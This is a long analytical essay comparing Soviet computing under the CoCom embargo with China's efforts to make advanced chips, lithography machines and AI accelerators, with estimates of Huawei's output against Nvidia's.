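The armed forces did better because they had priority and needed less. In 1985, the CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its important low-volume projects, but that everyone else would face shortages and delays. Hardly any ordinary people bought computers. Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* reported that the Agat, a Soviet home computer, cost at least $3,600, while a typical worker earned $2,500 a year.

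### What CoCom blocked and what got through

CoCom, the committee that coordinated the embargo, included the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Officials met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of restricted technologies, including computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. No treaty bound the members. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could request an exception by showing that it had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach the military. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes how these exceptions rose to thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. Members agreed to stop granting them after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but the lists were already out of date.

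Enforcement was also weak. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States controlled re-exports, so a buyer in another country could often resell a machine to the Soviet bloc. In 1963, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a department to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 of its agents worldwide were working on this, including about 60 at a consulate near Silicon Valley.

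In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell passed on internal documents that revealed the scale of the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), Soviet collectors met more than 3,500 specific requests from industry for hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980, and about 70% of the items they obtained were subject to export controls. The US Defense Department calculated from the Farewell papers that such acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

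That calculation is hard to reconcile with the CIA's estimate of eight to nine years in 1986, or with the National Academies' finding that the acquisitions had not reduced the West's overall lead. The estimates may differ partly because they measured different things. A stolen design can bring forward the first Soviet chip of a given type by years without enabling a factory to make it well.

CoCom did stop some important sales. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union got a good deal of Western chipmaking equipment for its laboratories and plants, but it could not buy a complete chip factory. The US government also refused to let an American company export two plants for making magnetic tapes and disks, worth nearly $50 million.

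### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

The most notorious breach concerned submarines. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, supplied the Soviet Union with nine-axis milling machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The Japanese paperwork described the machines as an older, unrestricted model, and the Norwegian paperwork the controls as spare parts for a civilian plant.

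The machines had arrived by early 1984. A shipyard in Leningrad used them to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder to track. After the sale became public in 1987, the United States imposed sanctions on both suppliers.

The equipment cost about $17 million, and a widely cited estimate put the damage to the United States at $30 billion. Merton notes that this estimate rested mainly on an exaggerated claim that the navy would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines. The affair still shows how much a few machines can matter when a military programme lacks one manufacturing step. The Soviet Union could benefit from the milling machines without learning to build them.

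### Did the embargo cause the gap?

The economist Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet technology imports, judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it delayed progress. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. As Lind and Mastanduno report it, the figure covers the whole lead, not just the part that controls caused. Mountain was assessing a policy his own office carried out.

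Soviet behaviour also suggests that the controls mattered. Otherwise, Moscow would hardly have spent so much on smuggling and espionage or lobbied so hard against the controls. But this shows only that they raised the cost of foreign technology, not how much better Soviet computers would have been without them.

The rival explanation is that the Soviet Union had too little capacity to absorb foreign technology. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a study from the Hoover History Lab at Stanford, attribute the gap mainly to dependence on foreign technology, poor absorption and a stagnant research system. They observe that the gap did not close between 1969, when Washington relaxed its controls, and 1979, when it tightened them. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because the controls on chipmaking equipment were never removed.

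Soviet factory managers had little reason to introduce new products. Their main task was to meet a production quota, and a new product interrupted production and put the quota at risk. Their customers usually had no other supplier. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) found that thirty ministries were involved in personal computers, and that planners blocked many factories' ideas for not being in an authorised plan. Soviet managers spent much of the day trying to secure materials, equipment and workers, while American managers spent it gathering information about markets and technology.

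Secrecy and rivalry wasted some of what the spies obtained. Galeev and Sastry found that institutes unknowingly duplicated each other's work, and that a truck factory, weapons plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer.

Central planning and the embargo are difficult to separate as explanations because each changed the effect of the other. An embargo does little harm to a country that could not have made good use of the machines it was denied, so the same embargo would have hurt a better-run Soviet Union more. An embargo can also reduce a country's ability to use technology by cutting its engineers off from the suppliers and colleagues who would have taught them. Nobody can observe how Soviet computing would have developed under central planning with free trade.

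Technology that the Soviet Union obtained legally offers a partial test. If the embargo was the main problem, Soviet industry should have used such technology well. Often it did not:

- Xerox sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that many stood unused and that 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand, according to Merton.
- Managers of imported chemical plants made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise.
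- A Japanese company built a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an early way of storing data on magnetically coated wires. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of its capacity. The CIA reports that the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

The slow adaptation of IBM's public software supports the same conclusion. But East Germany, which also had a planned economy and faced the same embargo, built the best engineered of the early Ryad computers, the ES-1040, which could load IBM's operating system without changes. The CIA credited East German skills and access to Western technology, particularly through West Germany. Planning therefore did not rule out good computers, and access to technology helped. On balance, the evidence suggests that Soviet computing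 would have trailed badly even without CoCom, and that CoCom somewhat lengthened the lag in chips.

### How copying locks in a lag

Copying caused a delay that better management could have shortened but not eliminated. The follower has to wait until the original has proved successful, then obtain it, redesign it for local parts, build a prototype and equip a factory. Meanwhile, the leader is working on a replacement. The two generations of Ryad computers show the resulting lag.

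| Stage | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's original appears | 1964–65 (System/360) | 1970–71 (System/370) |
| First Soviet-bloc prototypes | 1971 | 1976 |
| First deliveries | 1972 | 1979 |
| Lag | 7 to 8 years | 8 to 9 years |

The first Ryad computers were obsolete when they reached customers because IBM was already selling the System/370. By then, the Soviet bloc had trained staff and adapted programs for IBM's design, and switching to a different one would have wasted that investment. So engineers began copying the System/370, and the cycle repeated.

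A follower that needs seven years to copy a product is always at least seven years behind. If performance doubles every two years, the leader's newest machine will be about eleven times as fast as the copy, and the gap grows if each new generation takes longer to copy.

In 1980 the CIA predicted that the lag would grow, and that the Soviet bloc's general-purpose computers of the late 1980s would be comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, more than fifteen years behind. Soviet users would need about seven years to recover their investment in each generation, and IBM was moving more of its software into proprietary microcode, which was harder to obtain. Imported factories did not solve the problem, since they could be obsolete on arrival. The Japanese company that built the Yerevan plant stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976, the year it handed over the factory.

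Copying does not always lead to such a trap. Several Western companies had brought out successful computers based on IBM's System/360 before the Soviet bloc committed itself to copying it in 1969. These companies copied faster because they could make or buy good components. Copying can also be the first step of re-innovation. The Soviet Union had designers good enough to re-innovate in the 1950s and 1960s, but it committed its main computer programme to following IBM.

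### How China differs from the Soviet Union

China's absorptive capacity is much greater. Lind and Mastanduno emphasise that Chinese companies compete internationally and have repeatedly improved on foreign technology. In solar power, for example, they drew on Australian research and Californian venture capital, while the government encouraged demand at home. China now supplies about 80% of the world's solar cell exports and about 80% of its lithium-ion batteries.

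Soviet chip factories lacked the volume that consumer markets give Chinese manufacturers. A company that sells millions of phones or cars quickly learns which parts fail and has money for the next model. Soviet computers rarely sold even in other Eastern bloc countries, according to Galeev and Sastry.

Trade also makes a united embargo harder to maintain against China than it was against the Soviet bloc. The Warsaw Pact countries accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can retaliate by restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers need. CoCom has no equivalent for China, so the United States negotiates with each supplier country separately. Chinese companies have used the delays between different governments' announcements to stockpile equipment.

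People also move more freely now than in the Soviet era. Two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, defected to the Soviet bloc and helped found Soviet microelectronics, but such cases were extremely rare. China has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, along with top graduates of foreign universities, partly through state schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program. These engineers bring practical knowledge that a stolen blueprint leaves out, such as how to adjust a machine when its output starts to decline.

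Levin and colleagues argue that China shares several of the Soviet Union's organisational faults, though they accept that it absorbs technology better. State-owned and mixed-ownership companies accounted for 67.6% of business research spending in 2019. Universities carried out only about 7% of China's research in 2018 and had weak links with industry. In the defence sector, managers work within a rigid hierarchy, information flows poorly, and engineers rely heavily on imitation. The Communist Party's growing influence over private companies could discourage the variety of approaches that innovation depends on.

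Soviet ministries bid against each other for one IBM computer. Chinese companies and local governments have similarly stockpiled AI chips inefficiently, and Galeev and Sastry describe a central government effort to coordinate the provinces better.

The Hoover comparison probably overstates how much these faults matter for AI, though the faults are real. Much of its evidence on imitation and hierarchy comes from studies of the defence industry published in 2014 and 2015, while many of China's leading AI developers are commercial companies that compete for customers. The comparison applies better to state-directed work on chipmaking machines, since a domestic toolmaker with guaranteed buyers has less reason to respond to what they need.

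## Can China make advanced chips without foreign machines?

China cannot yet make advanced chips without foreign machines. SMIC makes chips about as dense as those TSMC began producing in 2020, but it prints them on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Chinese toolmakers supply a growing share of the equipment for other steps. In 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai started producing the type of printing machine that SMIC's best chips require, at a rate of about five a year. China has only a prototype of the next generation of machine, and it had made no working chips when Reuters revealed it in December 2025.

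### Why lithography is the hardest step

Lithography is the hardest step in chipmaking because it determines how small the features can be. The machine also has to line up each new pattern with the ones underneath to within a few nanometres. A standard formula gives the smallest feature that a single exposure can print:

smallest feature = *k*₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the machine can focus onto the silicon. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, such as the light-sensitive coating and the mask that carries the pattern. For dense lines, *k*₁ cannot fall below 0.25, and 0.3 is difficult but realistic to achieve.

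| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature at *k*₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 12 nm |

Immersion machines keep a layer of water between the lens and the silicon, which raises the numerical aperture and lets them print smaller features. EUV light has one-fourteenth the wavelength of the light used in immersion machines, but EUV features are only about three and a half times smaller because EUV machines focus a much narrower cone of light.

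EUV lithography is difficult because almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes how ASML's machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma at 200,000°C that gives off the light. The mirrors take months to make. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. Each machine costs about $250 million, and ASML has never sold one to a customer in China.

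### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips with DUV

Engineers measure a chip's patterns by their pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, since no part of a 7 nm chip measures 7 nm. If lines and gaps are equally wide, the pitch is twice the smallest feature. At a *k*₁ of 0.3, immersion DUV can therefore print a pitch of about 86 nm in one exposure, and EUV about 25 nm. SMIC's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, and it has no EUV machines, so it has to build up such patterns in several steps.

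One method is to print half the lines, then shift the mask and print the other half in the gaps. Another is to print a set of lines and coat their sides with a thin film. Engineers then remove the original lines, leaving two walls of film in place of each line. Repeating the process turns each original line into four.

Researchers at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, cut open a recent SMIC chip and measured its layers. They concluded in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) that SMIC probably made the transistor fins, which are 32 nm apart, from printed lines 128 nm apart. The measurements of the other layers are also consistent with this method.

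| Part of the chip | Pitch | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | quadrupling |
| Lowest wires | 32.5 nm | quadrupling |
| Next two layers of wires | 38 and 40 nm | doubling |
| Wires higher up | 80–82 nm and more | single exposure |

Doubling should work down to a pitch of about 43 nm at a *k*₁ of 0.3. SMIC's 38 and 40 nm layers are slightly finer than that, so the company must be running its machines very close to their physical limit. An EUV machine could in principle print every pitch in the table with one exposure.

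Each added step is another chance to ruin the chip. Suppose that 98% of chips survive any one step. A layer that needs four steps instead of one then has a yield of 0.98⁴, or about 92%. With ten such layers, the yield falls to about 45%, compared with 82% if each layer needed only one step. SMIC does not publish its figures, so these are only illustrative, but an analyst at the teardown firm TechInsights, quoted by 3DTested, expected "significant yield challenges" from the way SMIC patterns its finest wires. Extra steps also take up machine time, so a factory needs more machines to make the same number of chips.

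### SMIC's most advanced process

SMIC's most advanced production process is N+3, the third version of its 7 nm technology. SMIC was shipping the first version, N+1, by 2022. N+2 followed in 2023 in a Huawei phone processor. It is said to be a close copy of TSMC's 7 nm process, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in a phone Huawei released late that year.

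TechInsights found that the processor's N+3 process was significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, though some observers had expected a 5 nm chip. STEEL Team and colleagues measured N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. Reaching that density with DUV alone is a real achievement. SMIC's lowest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest processors, but this comparison is misleading because it covers only one layer.

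Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagship phones from three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does integer calculations 20% faster on 1 watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing process.

Huawei says its newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, has 55% higher transistor density without a newer manufacturing process (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). It achieved this by stacking two pieces of silicon. Photographs of the chip, described by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), show logic on one piece and memory on the other. A commentator who studied the photographs thinks SMIC made the logic on its N+3 process and the memory on the older N+2. Because Huawei uses the chip only in its most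 expensive models, the commentator also suspects that the yield of the finished stack is still low.

Huawei's density figure counts transistors on both layers but the area of only one, so it is not comparable with the density of a flat chip. Stacking does have benefits, because signals travel shorter distances. The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that the new chip narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple in phone processors from about four years to three.

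SMIC can probably shrink its transistors further without EUV. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that a future N+4 process could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about as dense as TSMC's 5 nm process from 2020. This would require quadruple patterning on at least one more layer of wiring. They consider each change plausible on its own, but expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the previous step did, with less room for error.

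China's advanced chipmaking still depends on foreign equipment. SMIC developed N+3 with machines it had bought before 2022 and some domestic tools, according to 3DTested. It also had little spare capacity. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that in August 2026 SMIC was still China's only 7 nm-class foundry, was running at 93.7% of its total capacity and was raising prices. The government has directed it to license N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, according to STEEL Team and colleagues. A licence doesn't provide the machines, so Hua Hong will need its own immersion DUV machines.

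### What the state has paid for

China launched a national chip fund in 2014. MERICS puts the fund's three rounds at 139 billion yuan, 204 billion yuan and, in 2024, 340 billion yuan, or about $95 billion in total. Many provinces and cities also invest through their own funds. CSIS cites an estimate of $150 billion for all public funding, almost three times the $52.7 billion that the United States authorised in its CHIPS Act of 2022.

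The money helped build a large industry, but Chinese factories supplied about 30% of the country's chips, short of the government's main target of 70% by the end of 2025. The fund also did less for chipmaking machines than the government had intended. Its second round was meant for weak points in the supply chain, but MERICS found that large parts of both early rounds went to chip factories. A new factory that uses foreign machines raises China's output but doesn't reduce its dependence on those machines.

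Tsinghua Unigroup, a company part-owned by Tsinghua University, borrowed heavily to buy other chip companies and build factories. It defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through a bankruptcy restructuring. Some of what it had paid for survived, including YMTC, now China's top maker of memory chips for data storage. The losses fell mainly on investors and creditors, and China kept YMTC's factory and engineers.

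The Wuhan foundry HSMC left much less behind. Its founders set it up in 2017, planning to spend 128 billion yuan, almost as much as the first round of the national fund, on making 14 nm and 7 nm chips. They had little industry experience, but they won the support of a district government and hired a former TSMC research chief to run the company. HSMC ran out of money in 2020 and closed the following year without starting production.

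The Soviet bomb programme also paid for plants that never worked properly, but these were alternative routes to a goal that other plants reached. HSMC, by contrast, was a weaker attempt at what SMIC was already doing. Local officials wanted a chip industry in their own district and could not judge whether HSMC's founders could build one. Asia Times reports that inefficiency and corruption scandals have also weakened parts of the lithography effort.

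Huawei has since become the main coordinator of Chinese chipmaking. Its investment arm, Hubble, buys stakes across the supply chain, often alongside a fund owned by the city of Shenzhen. Huawei also has access to up to 70% of SMIC's 7 nm capacity, according to MERICS. Because Huawei designs chips and needs someone to make them, it is better placed than a district government to spot a hopeless project. But it also competes with other Chinese chip designers for the same scarce capacity.

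### Machines for etching and deposition

Deposition machines add thin films to the silicon, and etching machines cut patterns into those films. Chinese companies have made more progress with these machines than with lithography. Before the export controls tightened in 2022, domestic companies supplied 10–15% of all the chipmaking equipment sold in China. CSIS reports that their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and that it has reached 40% in etching and deposition.

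Most of these sales are probably for older processes, and foreign companies still supply the other 60% of the etching and deposition market. Some of the know-how also came from abroad. Gerald Yin, for example, worked for the American toolmakers Lam Research and Applied Materials before founding AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of etching machines, in 2004.

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition. KLA is a weak benchmark because it mainly makes inspection equipment. Lam Research, Applied Materials and Japan's Tokyo Electron would be better ones.

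Progress in deposition and etching tools matters more for China than it would for a country with EUV lithography machines. Each time SMIC doubles a pattern, it has to deposit another film and etch it away, so its workaround for lacking EUV relies heavily on the kinds of machine that Chinese companies make best.

### Immersion DUV machines

Immersion DUV is the most advanced lithography that Chinese factories have, and ASML has nearly all the market. The new Chinese manufacturer, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that two state-owned shareholders set up the company in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. The company took on engineers from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment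 (SMEE), an established lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei that began testing a prototype in 2025.

Aishengna reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James, so Aishengna's 2027 target is about 15% of ASML's output. Aishengna intends to supply SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered the first five machines, which are for 28 nm chips, by the end of July and that factories were testing them.

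An immersion machine that prints 28 nm chips in one exposure can in principle make 7 nm chips by patterning the same layer several times. But this requires much more precise alignment, because the errors from each exposure add up. The machine also has to stay precise while it processes thousands of silicon wafers, the discs on which factories make chips. Analysts at JP Morgan doubted that a handful of machines revealed much about high-volume production, and a person familiar with the project told Reuters that the machines were far from matching ASML's.

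An earlier announcement also gives reason for doubt. China caused a stir a few years ago by announcing a DUV machine, but by October 2026 Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, had still not heard of any factory using it for mass production (quoted in Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not make immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The first deliveries a month later do not contradict that forecast, because five machines under test are far from commercial scale, though *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, presents them as an embarrassment for it. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives a later date, 2038, for the first viable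 Chinese machine capable of 7 nm. Both dates will look too pessimistic if SMIC accepts the current machines for production and Aishengna delivers 20 more in 2027.

It is hard to say how much these machines rely on foreign parts. SMEE claims that over 90% of the key components in its machines for printing circuits on silicon are domestic (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). The figure comes from the company itself, and it doesn't reflect how hard the remaining components are to make, so a machine with a foreign lens could still exceed 90%.

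Some of the domestic parts probably began as copies. Reuters found that a team of about 100 recent graduates was taking apart components of DUV and EUV machines and putting them back together. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component receives a bonus.

A factory with Chinese machines would also need photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type that immersion DUV uses, according to James. Photoresist deteriorates in storage, so it is harder to stockpile than machines and a more immediate weakness if supplier countries cut off exports.

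Chinese chipmakers are still buying large numbers of ASML's less advanced DUV machines. China accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. For now, Chinese-made machines are therefore most valuable as insurance in case foreign governments block further sales or stop ASML from servicing the machines it has already sold.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

The EUV machine that former ASML engineers built in Shenzhen has been working since early 2025. In December 2025 Reuters reported that it produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. The government wants it to make chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

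These claims come from anonymous sources, so some caution is appropriate. But Asia Times noted that *Global Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, attacked the report's tone without denying that the laboratory exists.

An ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The Chinese engineers failed to make theirs that compact, so they built a much larger one to get more power. It fills almost an entire factory floor. That size matters little for a test machine, but it would be expensive in a factory that needed dozens.

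The project relies on foreign help in three ways.

- **People.** The team includes recently retired, Chinese-born engineers from ASML, and insiders said that copying the machine would have been almost impossible without them. From 2019 China offered chip specialists working abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Some recruits worked under false names, with identity cards to match.
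- **Parts.** Besides salvaging older ASML machines, the engineers buy components from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the real buyer. The prototype reportedly also contains export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.
- **Optics.** ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. This is the main reason its machine lags behind ASML's.

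Chinese institutions have still contributed substantially. An optics institute in Changchun, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the prototype operational by working out how to feed the light into its optical system, though the optics still need a lot of refinement. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and keeps its own teams so isolated that few employees know what other teams are doing. Similar secrecy led Soviet institutes to duplicate each other's work, but Huawei can at least see the whole project.

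Second-hand parts are enough for one prototype, but to build EUV machines in series, China would have to make every salvaged component itself, to the same precision each time. The project's engineers have an advantage over ASML's in 2001 because they know that commercial EUV works, and several of them helped build it. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, thinks success is technically feasible and only a matter of time.

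### EUV light sources

A machine that produces EUV light is still useless in a factory if the light is too weak. The coating on each wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so halving the power doubles the exposure time. ASML's light source can deliver close to 600 watts, according to Asia Times.

*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype EUV light source in October 2026. Its output is 15 watts, one-fortieth that of ASML's source. If a 600-watt machine could expose 200 wafers an hour, the same machine with 15 watts would expose about five. Langdao Silex claims that 90% of the source is domestic. The source is three to five years away from mass production, and its long-term stability is also a problem.

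Other Chinese teams have reported better figures. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reportedly reached about 100 watts by combining a laser with an electrical discharge. Some analysts doubt this method can reach much higher power, and manufacturers normally use it to inspect masks and test coatings, not to print chips.

Lin Nan, who was a scientist at ASML from 2015 to 2021 and then joined a state optics institute in Shanghai, leads a third team. Like ASML, the team vaporises droplets of tin with a laser, but it uses a solid-state laser instead of a carbon dioxide one. In an experiment published in 2025, the team converted 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with 3.2% in a similar Dutch experiment in 2019. Commercial machines need about 5.5%, and the team believes 6% is theoretically possible.

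The choice of laser is an example of re-innovation. China already has a large solid-state laser industry, and using its products avoids patents on carbon dioxide systems. Lin brought knowledge from ASML but did not copy its light source. It is unknown whether Lin's source can match ASML's, because an efficient laboratory experiment can still produce far too little total power for a factory.

The South Korean experts Jo interviewed doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, points out that state-funded projects have to show results and that prototypes attract more funding. Ahn suspects that China also wants to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless.

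The insiders' date of 2030 may be consistent with this scepticism, because it refers to the first working chips from a prototype, which can be slow, unreliable and full of salvaged parts. A viable machine has to print good chips all day at an acceptable cost, and ASML took about 18 years to get there from its first prototype.

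## Can China make enough AI chips to replace Nvidia's?

China cannot yet make enough AI chips to replace Nvidia's. Chinese companies supply most of the AI chips sold in China, but largely because Nvidia now sells almost none there. Huawei, the biggest Chinese maker, adds roughly 4% as much compute each year as Nvidia does, and its customers want far more chips than it can deliver.

### How Huawei comes to 5% of Nvidia's compute

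*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025) compares the total compute of the chips that Huawei and Nvidia make each year. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, helped design the American chip controls and wants to keep them.

The estimate measures performance as the export rules do, by multiplying a chip's calculations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) reports that 384 of Huawei's 910C chips deliver 300 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, or about 0.78 petaflops each. On the export-rule measure, a 910C has about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's H200 and about a fifth of that of Nvidia's best chip of 2025.

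The sum is easiest to follow with everything counted in 910Cs. McGuire assumed that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips. About a fifth of Nvidia's chips belonged to its older Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and each of those is worth 1.25 910Cs. The rest belonged to the Blackwell generation. The Wire China gives McGuire's result as 5.3%, which implies that the average Blackwell chip was worth about 3.9 910Cs:

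Huawei's share = 0.8 million ÷ (0.9 million × 1.25 + 3.6 million × 3.9) ≈ 5.3%

McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and that Nvidia's output would grow by half each year. Dividing each forecast share by the ratio of Huawei's chip output to Nvidia's gives the average Huawei chip's performance relative to the average Nvidia chip's.

| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Ratio of numbers | Ratio of performance | Huawei's compute as share of Nvidia's |
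|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% | 30% | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 14% | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 5% | 2% |

In this forecast, Huawei catches up with Nvidia in the number of chips but still falls behind in compute because Nvidia's chips improve so quickly. Huawei's own chips hardly improve by this measure. The Ascend 950, which follows the 910C, delivers 1 petaflop with 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 64% as high as the 910C.

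That comparison slightly understates the 950's performance. Unlike the 910C, the 950 natively supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, which make training and running models more efficient, so it should be faster for developers who use them. McGuire also suggested in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the 950 might contain one die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, while the 910C contains two. If so, Huawei's engineers improved the die.

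To replace Nvidia at home, China needs to match only the compute Nvidia would sell there, not its worldwide output. Before the export controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China. If China still wanted that share of Nvidia's compute, Huawei's output would have covered about a quarter of the need in 2025 and would cover at most a tenth in 2027. Other Chinese makers would add only a little. Cambricon, one of the largest, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, and McGuire calculated that this many of its best chips would equal 12% of Huawei's assumed compute for 2025.

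### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the 2% forecast for 2027 depends on each.

| Change | Huawei's share in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Huawei makes 2 million chips, not 4 million | 1% |
| Huawei makes 8 million chips | 4% |
| All of Huawei's chips are the newer Ascend 960 | 4% |
| Nvidia's output stays at 4.5 million chips | 4.5% |
| Nvidia's chips improve at their historical rate | about 3% |
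| Nvidia's chips stop improving after 2025 | about 7.5% |

Nvidia's rate of improvement matters most. McGuire took it from the company's plans, under which the average chip becomes almost four times as powerful in two years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found a slower historical rate. Performance with 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, so it grew about 2.6-fold in two years. Huawei's share would fall even at that pace.

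The largest uncertainty for 2025 is how many chips Huawei made. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, which would put Huawei's share at 1.3%. In a report to the US government, Nvidia cited 1 million, which would put it at 6.6%. Nvidia was asking for permission to sell to China at the time, so it had an interest in making Huawei look strong. McGuire described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, but three months earlier SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had estimated 805,000. The 5% figure is therefore less generous to Huawei than McGuire suggests, though none of these estimates brings Huawei close to Nvidia.

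### What happened in 2026

Huawei introduced the Ascend 950PR, a version of the 950 for running models rather than training them, in March 2026. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in an autumn interview (界面新闻, *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达*, 2026) that it was not yet selling in large numbers. Systems built from the 950DT, the training version, were still in tests, and Xu expected volume deliveries around the end of the year. He also said that supply, not demand, was now limiting Ascend sales.

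In September Huawei announced that its next chip, the 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). The 960 has twice the computing power of the 950 and should slightly exceed the H200 on the export-rule measure. McGuire had expected no Huawei chip to do so until the end of 2027. But the new date is a company target, and the large systems that use the chip go on sale only in the second half of the year, so most of Huawei's 2027 output may still be 950s.

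The available figures on output differ in kind, and few of them are counts of chips that customers have received.

| Figure | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 Ascend chips in 2026 | Huawei's target, as reported in the press | ChinaTalk |
| 300,000 Cambricon chips in 2026 | Cambricon's target | McGuire |
| More than 1,000 large 910C systems in use by September 2026 | Huawei's count | 财经网 |
| 6% of AI chips sold worldwide in early 2026, or 3% after adjusting for performance | Estimate for Huawei by the research institute Epoch AI | The Wire China |

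Each of those 910C systems holds up to 384 chips, so 1,000 of them contain at most about 384,000. A year earlier Huawei had counted just over 300 systems, which means it added at most about 270,000 chips through these systems in twelve months. Huawei also sells chips in ordinary servers, so the number of systems doesn't show whether it is meeting its target.

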